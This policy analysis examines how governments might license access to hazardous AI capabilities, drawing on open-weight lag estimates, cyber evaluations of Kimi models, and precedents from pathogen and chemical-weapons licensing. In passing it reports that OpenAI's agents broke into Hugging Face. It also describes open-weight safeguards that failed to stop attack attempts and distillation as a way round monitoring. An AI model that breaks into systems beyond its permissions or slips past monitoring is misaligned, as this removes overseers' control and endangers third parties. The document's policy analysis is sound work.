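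The richest developers tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others follow as the cost of developing it falls. This spread involves no diversion, so better security for the original weights would not prevent it.

### Failed safeguards

The safeguards on recent open-weight models have been weak even before anyone removes them. AISI met little resistance when it evaluated two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

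A licensing authority could reasonably require the developer of a hosted model to report safeguard failures and repair them by a deadline, but the same requirement would be meaningless for published weights.

### Misuse by approved users

Safeguards offer little protection against misuse by an approved user, who already has permission to reach the hazardous capability. The developer's logs can help investigators after misuse has occurred. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping a database of a model's answers and matching it against text found elsewhere, or putting a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. Rewriting the text can remove the pattern, and the database raises privacy problems and can produce false matches.

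Approved users could also use a model's answers to train another one. The Stimson Center describes this practice, called distillation, as a way to make a smaller model imitate a larger one. Nobody would be monitoring the second model. A licence could forbid distillation and limit how many requests users make, but a security team that scans a lot of code has a legitimate reason to make many requests.

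Once an answer leaves the developer's computers, the hazard determines how much other controls can help. Someone who wants to make a poison still needs the ingredients, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals, not information about them. Software for attacking a network needs no ingredients, so an AI licence for hacking would have less support from other controls than one for chemistry.

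### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a licence can keep a capability scarce. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of general tests to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Epoch AI, a research group, has averaged the lag on its own index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

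The government evaluators AISI and CAISI have made their own estimates. AISI measured hacking ability, and CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading models across several subjects. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when the weights came out |
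| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days when the weights came out |
| Epoch AI | Average gap in general ability, 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several subjects | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

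By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was 93 days behind the closed model's. The gap had grown by a day each day since the weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The lag at release is more useful to a licensing authority because it measures how long only the closed model had that level of ability.

Private tests show a longer lag, perhaps because developers can train a model towards public test questions they have already seen. If so, the shorter estimates somewhat understate how far open-weight models lag. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

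General ability is a poor predictor of any one hazard. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure of general ability when its weights were released. But in the joint British and American evaluation, which gave models known Chrome browser flaws to exploit, it took full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

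None of these figures measures how far open models trail in virus design. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing it. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking material from the training data and from the environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

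Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it below DeepSeek's open model instead of above it. But the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of the new hacking ability probably came from the general coding skills that Moonshot left in.

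AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from December: K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither it nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot's cuts may have kept K3.1 Pro from being the best open-weight model at exploiting single flaws, but it was still the best at long attacks.

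Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few approved partners. Anyone with suitable computers could then run a model with comparable hacking ability without permission from a company or a government.

It would probably also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

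### Comparison with new drugs

Generic controls stop chemists from escaping a drug schedule by altering a listed molecule. A list of AI capabilities would similarly cover a model that someone had renamed or slightly retrained.

Enforcement is the harder problem. A new opioid has to be manufactured, shipped and sold, and every batch gives customs officers and police another chance to find it, whereas a developer has to publish a model's weights only once. The developer may also be in another country and may not be trying to evade any law. Moonshot, for example, wanted a model that was good at coding, and much of the hacking ability came with that.

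Foreign governments may not fill the gap. In October, China proposed controls that would ban exports of AI for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find software flaws, but they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

### A licence that takes 12 months

Suppose a university applies for a licence on the day a closed model comes out, and waits the 12 months that British academics reported waiting for Schedule 1 drug licences. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, anyone can download a comparable model eight months before the university gets its licence. The table compares that 12-month wait with Anthropic's two-week target for its Red Team tier.

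| Open-weight lag | Licence after two weeks | Licence after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 50 days before the open model | 10 months after it |
| 4 months | About 3½ months before | 8 months after |
| 7 months | About 6½ months before | 5 months after |
| 10 months | About 9½ months before | 2 months after |

By AISI's estimate for hacking, a licence for one named model would stop mattering after four to seven months. A licence that took 12 months to obtain would arrive too late even on the longest estimate, and would have held back only the people who applied, not those who waited for a downloadable model. Anderljung and Hazell accept that restricting a capability can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and call the balance between the two the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff".

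The team would still need the closed model if it wanted to study that model itself, for example to test its safeguards. A licence for the whole tier would also let the team wait once and then have access to each new model as it appeared. Such a licence would remain useful for as long as closed models stayed ahead, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

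A licence covering a whole tier would therefore suit hacking research much better than a separate licence for each model. It would be more like the British domestic licence, which can cover a schedule of drugs, than the American registration, which is for a particular protocol.

### How much models change in a year

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At that rate, they would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the end of the university's year-long wait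 for a licence.

The trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated about the same tenfold growth rate and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, though it had not slowed by November.

With task length doubling every 3.6 months, an open-weight model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little under half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

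Task length is still only a rough guide to hazard. METR's tasks are largely about software, so results on them are weak evidence of what a model can do with viruses or chemical weapons. A short answer to the wrong person can be more dangerous than a month of programming. A 50% success rate may be higher than an attacker needs if they can try many times, and far too low if they have only one chance.

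The measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January version and estimated how long the rest would take, and the trend depended somewhat on which tasks METR included. An authority could use task length to decide when to retest a model, but it should base a listing on tests of the hazard itself.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

Supporters of restriction can reply that a delay of four to seven months is worth having, even if it always ends. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues similarly suggest that the first developers to reach a capability could use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

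For this to work, defenders would have to get access early in the period, which rules out a 12-month licence. They would also need enough people to repair the flaws the models find. The Stimson Center warns that software patching systems often cannot keep up with the reports they already receive, and a model that is better at finding flaws would add more.

Security fixes must then reach users before attackers learn from them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October report in which GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A software maker that publishes its fixes weeks before shipping them could lose much of the benefit of early access, and hospitals and factories that install updates slowly would lose more.

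The delay also has to hold in practice. It would disappear if someone stole the weights in the first week, and a foreign developer with an equally good model could end it at any time. A licensing authority would need to measure the delay regularly for each hazard and shorten its own procedures as the delay shrank.

A few months' warning helps less in biology, because vaccines take so long to develop. Pilz and colleagues caution that attackers may have a large advantage there even against defenders with better models, and advise governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of such capabilities. A short delay might still be enough to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

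## Who would hold the licence and who would issue it

A licence is useful only if an authority can identify, inspect and punish its holder. For an unguarded AI model, the holder could be a qualified individual, an institution, a named project at a named site, the company that developed the model, or a state laboratory.

Suppose a virologist at a British university who helped develop a vaccine wants to know how the virus might change to escape it. The public version of a virus-design model blocks the answers, so the virologist asks for a version without safeguards. The purpose is legitimate, but the same answers could help someone make the virus more dangerous.

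Drug schedules are an awkward model for licensing hazardous AI capabilities because they depend partly on whether a substance has a medical use. Governments also license work with pathogens and chemical weapons, under rules based primarily on how dangerous the material is.

### American rules for dangerous pathogens

American law calls certain pathogens and toxins "select agents", including Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and ricin. Under the US regulations published online in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, health officials list an agent because it could pose "a severe threat to public health and safety". An agent can be listed even if doctors use it. Botulinum toxin is in Tier 1, the most tightly controlled group, but approved medicines made from it are exempt.

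A laboratory needs a certificate of registration, which covers one location, specific agents and specific activities for up to three years. It must appoint a Responsible Official, who has authority to act for the institution, works on site and inspects every registered room at least once a year.

Each person with access also needs individual approval. The Attorney General first carries out a security risk assessment, checking for things such as suspected links to terrorism or work for a foreign power. Health or agriculture officials then decide whether to grant approval. This approval also lasts up to three years, and anyone refused can appeal.

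The institution must assess each person's suitability before giving them access to Tier 1 agents, and must keep assessing it afterwards. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour. Smallpox has the strictest rules, and anyone who works with it unescorted needs a Top Secret clearance. A few especially risky experiments need separate approval, even in a registered laboratory.

Officials carried out 196 inspections and denied access to 18 people in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025). It is hard to tell from the refusals how strict the checks are, because the most worrying people may never apply.

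A presidential order reprinted by CustomsMobile warned that the way agencies oversaw registered laboratories could discourage research. It told officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, which became Tier 1, and to consider shortening the rest of the list.

### Licences under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own Schedule 1, which has nothing to do with the drug schedules. It covers nerve agents, blister agents and a few toxins. Besides restricting the purposes for which countries may make and use these chemicals, the treaty restricts the amounts. Its text, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets these limits:

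| Where | Limit |
|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne at any time |
| Its one "single small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne, using reaction vessels of up to 100 litres |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year |
| Other approved facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each |
| Laboratories exempt from international declarations and inspections | Less than 100 g a year each, with no production for protective purposes |

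In Britain, a unit in the energy ministry issues the licences. The government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* says the unit visits each applicant's site with experts from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). A police counter-terrorism adviser separately reviews the security of the site and its staff. The licence states the purpose, the place and the maximum amount the holder may keep at any one time. The holder must keep records and send in a copy within 14 days of the licence expiring.

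Few organisations need a licence. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) reports 11 licensed organisations, two of which could produce the chemicals. Britain's single small-scale facility is at Dstl's Porton Down site, and international inspectors visited it in 2025.

### Whether these rules fit better than drug scheduling

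An authority could restrict a model that can design viruses or chemical weapons because it is dangerous, without having to claim that it has no accepted use. A virologist's vaccine work would then support a licence application without weakening the case for restricting the model.

The pathogen rules also suit things that can multiply. They exempt small quantities of toxins but not of live organisms, presumably because a laboratory can grow a few bacteria into a large stock. They treat anyone able to gain possession of an agent as having access to it. An AI law could use the same definition to cover a university's computer administrators as well as its virologists.

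Officials can exempt a weakened strain of a controlled pathogen if it no longer poses a severe threat, but the controls apply again if anyone restores its virulence. This is a precedent for exempting an AI model with strong safeguards until someone defeats them.

Quantity limits would work less well for AI, because model weights are not used up. The limit on facilities is more useful. An authority could allow only a few named sites to hold the weights of a virus-design model, though it would have to trust them not to make undeclared copies.

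Both systems also have fairly few users. Britain licensed 11 organisations for the most dangerous chemicals in 2025, whereas Anthropic had invited about 200 into Project Glasswing by June 2026. Many more organisations have security teams with good reasons to want the same tools. Site visits and a security assessment of every user would therefore be hard to apply to hacking capabilities, except perhaps the ability to attack networks unsupervised.

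### The developer's own permission

The developer needs a licence too. It has the model without safeguards before anyone else can apply to use it, and its staff may be the first to misuse it or lose control of it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A chemical manufacturer normally knows what it is about to make, so it can apply for a licence first. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare a new single small-scale facility at least 180 days before it starts work. An AI developer, however, may not find out that a model can design viruses until it tests the model after training. If holding such a model without a licence were always an offence, the developer would have a good reason not to run the test.

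American pathogen rules exempt a diagnostic laboratory from registration if it finds a select agent in a patient's sample, provided it secures the agent, reports it, and transfers or destroys it within a set time. An unlicensed developer that found a listed capability in its model could likewise have temporary permission to keep the model while it reported the result, restricted internal access and applied for a full licence.

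Some permission would have to come earlier, because a thief could steal the weights before the tests were complete. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a British campaign group, proposes a licence to train any model that needs more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting a system down. Large data centres would need a separate licence. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need one, but approval would be automatic if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

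ControlAI mainly wants to prevent AI that surpasses human intelligence, so its scheme is much broader than a research-only tier. Because the scheme uses a computing threshold, it would also miss small biological models. To cover those, regulators could require developers to register before training a model of any size on the most hazardous virus data.

Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ministers would instead prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering training data, to stop AI systems from getting better at listed skills, including designing chemical or biological weapons without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to publish their evidence and review it at least every six months. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban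 on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would regulate developers more tightly but would not create a licence that the virologist could apply for.

A developer's licence should cover making the model, securing it and supplying it to other licence holders. It should not let the company's own biologists use the model for any project they like. If they want to study a vaccine, they should need the same approval as the university.

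### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

The most detailed proposal for checking users of biological models is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paper *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It sorts these models into four levels of risk and distinguishes between giving a user the full model and letting the user send requests to a hosted one.

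| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not yet validated by experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
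| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host checks an email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution or group. To accept that the user has a reason, it also confirms their identity, for example by video call or government document, and looks for evidence, such as publications, that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, it also examines funding documents or the institution's oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

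Hosted access lowers the requirements by one step because the host can screen requests and watch for unusual patterns. The virologist's model would probably be at level 4, so hosted access would require proof of identity and a reason, but no check of the project.

That seems too lenient for this application, because the virologist wants the host to remove some of the safeguards that justify the lower requirement. Carter and Butchello note that companies making synthetic DNA often require more evidence for risky orders, including a biosafety officer's signature. They accept lighter checks for models because a model supplies only information. But for an unguarded virus-design model, the authority should check the project even if the weights never leave the developer's computers.

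The framework draws on interviews with developers, funders and other experts and on a workshop in September 2025, so it is informed opinion that has not been tested in practice. A fairness concern from the interviews is that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, not only software, to judge the evidence. Others warned that a platform run by the US government might put off foreign scientists, and that some researchers might fear losing funding if officials knew what they were studying.

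The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is planning similar tiers for an AI platform that will help design vaccines. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that responsible users anywhere in the world should be able to get the tools they need. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 said decisions about whom to trust should take local circumstances into account. Carter helped write both proposals, so their agreement is not independent support for the approach. CEPI's platform may, however, provide its first serious test.

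### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that universities and other research institutions do most of the checking of users. They borrow the idea from banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

Under their scheme, the virologist would apply to the university. The university would confirm the virologist's identity and role, consider the proposed use, and vouch for the virologist and the proposed use. The company hosting the model would decide which universities it trusted, with stricter standards for more dangerous models. It would also refuse anyone on a government terrorist or sanctions list.

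The host would then compare the model's output with the declared purpose. Feldman and colleagues give the example of an influenza vaccine researcher whose requests produce sequences resembling viral proteins. The system flags them, a person confirms that they fit the project, and the work continues. The same output would get a closer review if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy.

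The main penalty would be loss of access. A university that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share lists of confirmed violations so that offenders could not move to another company, as they probably can now.

Universities know their staff better than a distant company or ministry does, and they already have biosafety committees. But a university also wants grants and publications, which gives it a reason to approve its own researchers. On the other hand, the threat of losing all access might make a cautious university refuse anyone unusual, including a junior researcher with a strange but valuable idea.

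Feldman and colleagues suggest that start-ups and independent researchers could be sponsored by an established institution, or by a new kind of organisation that would vet small firms for a fee. A fee-charging sponsor would need close supervision, because it would earn more by approving more clients. Its fees could also make access too expensive for the people it was meant to help.

Feldman and colleagues accept that vouching would not stop every dishonest insider, or a government that set up a fake research institution. Vouching would also fail if the model's weights were public. For the riskiest models, they suggest the federal government could vet individual researchers as well, which would bring their scheme close to the select agent rules.

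### One application under five designs

The licence could go to a qualified individual, such as a virologist, after the authority checks their identity, qualifications and criminal record. The virologist could take it to another university, and someone without an institution could apply in the same way. But every student and technician on the team would need a licence too. Few virologists know how to secure a computer network, and no individual could pay for the damage from an epidemic. The authority would also learn little about what the virologist plans to do with the model.

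If the licence is issued to an institution, the university holds it and adds the virologist to its list of approved users, perhaps within days. Its biosafety committee reviews the work, its computer staff secure the connection, and a named official is responsible for both. If the virologist leaves, the university removes the access. A collaborator at an unlicensed university in Kenya cannot use the model unless the British university agrees to take responsibility for that person too.

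A licence could cover **a named project at a named site**. The application describes the vaccine, the virus, the questions for the model, the team, the computers and the finishing date. The developer can then relax only the safeguards that would block this work. This gives the authority the clearest view of the risk, but research often changes direction. If the model predicts a variant that the vaccine cannot stop, the virologist may want to redesign the vaccine, which could require an amendment. The licence should therefore allow for foreseeable next steps, and amendments should be decided within days.

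The developer could hold the only licence and treat the virologist as a customer. This is roughly the current arrangement, with the state supervising the company. It is quick, and the company can monitor every request. However, the company would choose whose research went ahead, and the virologist could not make it supply the model. If something went wrong, the injured parties could sue a wealthy business, though its contract might pass the costs on to the university.

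If a state laboratory holds the licence, the virologist sends the question there or visits, and the laboratory's staff run the model. They check the predictions and release only those the vaccine study needs. The university never has direct access to the model. This is the safest design if the laboratory has good security, but its staff may know little about the particular virus. The virologist also has to wait behind other projects, including any that ministers consider more urgent.

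| Holder | Competence | Containing the model | Liability | Conflict of interest | Small or foreign teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Easy to check in science, harder in computer security | Weak | Could face prosecution but not pay for serious damage | Wants results | Best for independent researchers |
| Institution | Usually has safety and security staff | Fairly good | Can pay, and has access to lose | Wants grants and publications | Difficult without a sponsor |
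| Project at a site | The authority can match it to the work | Good | Needs an institution behind it | Outsiders can see the plan | Possible, but with a lot of paperwork |
| Developer | Knows the model better than the science | Good at monitoring | Can pay, but may pass on the cost | Earns money from access | Depends on company policy |
| State laboratory | Should be strong on security | Good | The state pays | May favour ministers' priorities | Could serve small teams free, but may exclude foreigners |

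For virus design, combining several permissions would work better than licensing a single holder. The developer would have a licence to hold and supply the model. The university would register and appoint a responsible official. Each member of the team would pass an individual check, and an outside body would approve the project. This is close to how American laboratories already get permission to work with Ebola virus.

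It would be excessive for finding software flaws, where the user may be a hospital that needs an answer the same day. An institutional licence with a named official should be enough for most of that work.

Whatever the combination of licence holders, the law would need to state who is liable for what, or each could blame the others. The developer could be responsible for stolen weights and failed monitoring, the university for unauthorised users and poor supervision, and the virologist for lying about the project. If a state laboratory held a licence, the law would also have to apply to the state itself, as the prohibitions in ControlAI's bill would.

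### What the AI Biosecurity Lab could hold

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an organisation that could fill part of the state laboratory's role. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money, and will work with Dstl and the national agencies for human and animal health.

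Holding unguarded models for other scientists would suit the lab's purpose, though the government has not said that it will do this. The lab could keep a virus-design model in a secure computing environment and let approved university teams send in their work. The virologist would then not need a separate contract with each developer, and a small university would not need its own secure facility. The Cabinet Office says the lab will work with foreign partners, so it could also help the Kenyan collaborator.

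The lab will depend heavily on the companies whose models it uses. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Neither contribution is in cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company that withdrew its models could stop a project even if the lab had a government licence and money left.

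OpenAI will provide access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, which excludes dangerous gain-of-function research. The lab might therefore be unable to do some of the work that a research-only tier would be meant to allow. A law could require developers to supply listed models to licensed public-interest laboratories, perhaps for a fair price, but ministers have not proposed this.

Because of this dependence, the lab should not decide who gets a licence or judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. It would also be an applicant, and could compete with the universities whose applications it was judging.

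### Who would issue the licence

| Issuer | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | Criminal record checks, inspectors and links to the police | Little knowledge of AI, and slow drug licensing |
| Health or science regulator | Can judge the research and its benefits | Little knowledge of hacking |
| Technical institute, such as AISI | Can test models and safeguards | Has no licensing powers at present |
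| Trade ministry | Experience with export licences and confidential business information | Also has to promote trade |
| AI company | Fast, and knows its own model | Judges its own customers and product |

The Home Office could start issuing licences sooner than any other British body, because it already has licensing staff and legal procedures. But its drug licensing is slow, and its inspectors would need a lot of help to decide whether an AI model could leave a test environment.

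A health regulator would be well suited to license the virologist. American health officials run most of the select agent programme, and they can weigh the value of a vaccine against the danger of a virus. They would be much less suited to license research on attacks against computer networks. A government could assign each hazard to a different regulator, but a general model may have several hazardous capabilities, and its developer would then need several licences. The presidential order on select agents shows that poorly managed oversight can deter honest researchers even when every agency has a good reason to be involved.

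AISI is the best technically qualified public body in Britain, having tested unreleased models with their safeguards off. ControlAI wants to turn it into an independent regulator with the power to license developers. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at an event in Parliament in September also called for advanced AI to be licensed and for AISI to be given a legal basis.

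There is a good argument against making AISI the licensing authority. Companies currently give it early access to their models voluntarily, and they might share less if it could refuse them a licence. The law could require them to cooperate, but they could comply without volunteering anything more. AISI might learn more if it remained a tester and a separate licensing authority had to consider its reports.

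Trade ministries are a less obvious choice, but they have done similar work. *A Guide to Licensing and Trade Controls* (2001) shows that Britain's chemical weapons authority was then part of the Department of Trade and Industry, though it has since moved to the energy ministry. Neither ministry is an obvious choice to make decisions about nerve agents, which suggests that the choice of ministry matters less than who inspects the laboratory and checks the applicant. The US Commerce Department's handling of Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a poor example of licensing mainly because the department published no criteria, and a health ministry could have made the same mistake.

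A company should not issue the legal licence for its own model, because it has conflicts of interest. It could still do some of the preliminary checks, as banks do on their customers, and suspend a user immediately if it saw signs of misuse. The public authority would then decide whether to revoke the licence.

### Separating expert advice from the decision

Britain already divides chemical weapons licensing among several bodies. Dstl's experts assess the research and the laboratory, police advisers assess security, and the energy ministry decides. The energy ministry also approves export licences, which a unit in the business and trade ministry then issues. Similarly, under American pathogen rules, the Attorney General assesses security and health or agriculture officials make the final decision.

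In the virologist's case, AISI could report what the model can do and which safeguards the project needs relaxed. A panel of biologists could judge whether the vaccine study justified the risk and whether a guarded model would be good enough. The police could check the team. A small licensing authority would make the decision based on these reports.

This arrangement makes mistakes easier to trace. If the authority refused the application even though all three reports were favourable, the virologist could ask why. If a single body did everything, it could refuse the application because of a weak scientific case or an unexplained security worry, and the virologist would not know which to address.

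An authority that receives separate advice may still ignore it. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the minister grant a licence on whatever terms "he thinks fit". An AI law could require the authority to publish its advisers' scientific and technical findings, with dangerous details removed, and to give reasons whenever it departed from them. Security findings about individuals would usually have to stay private, but an independent appeal body could see them.

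Three sets of advisers could also take three times as long if they worked one after another. They should work at the same time and to a deadline. American rules allow officials to speed up a person's security assessment for good cause, including a public health emergency, and to exempt an organisation temporarily so it can help with the response. The virologist would need a similar route if the virus started spreading while the application was under review.
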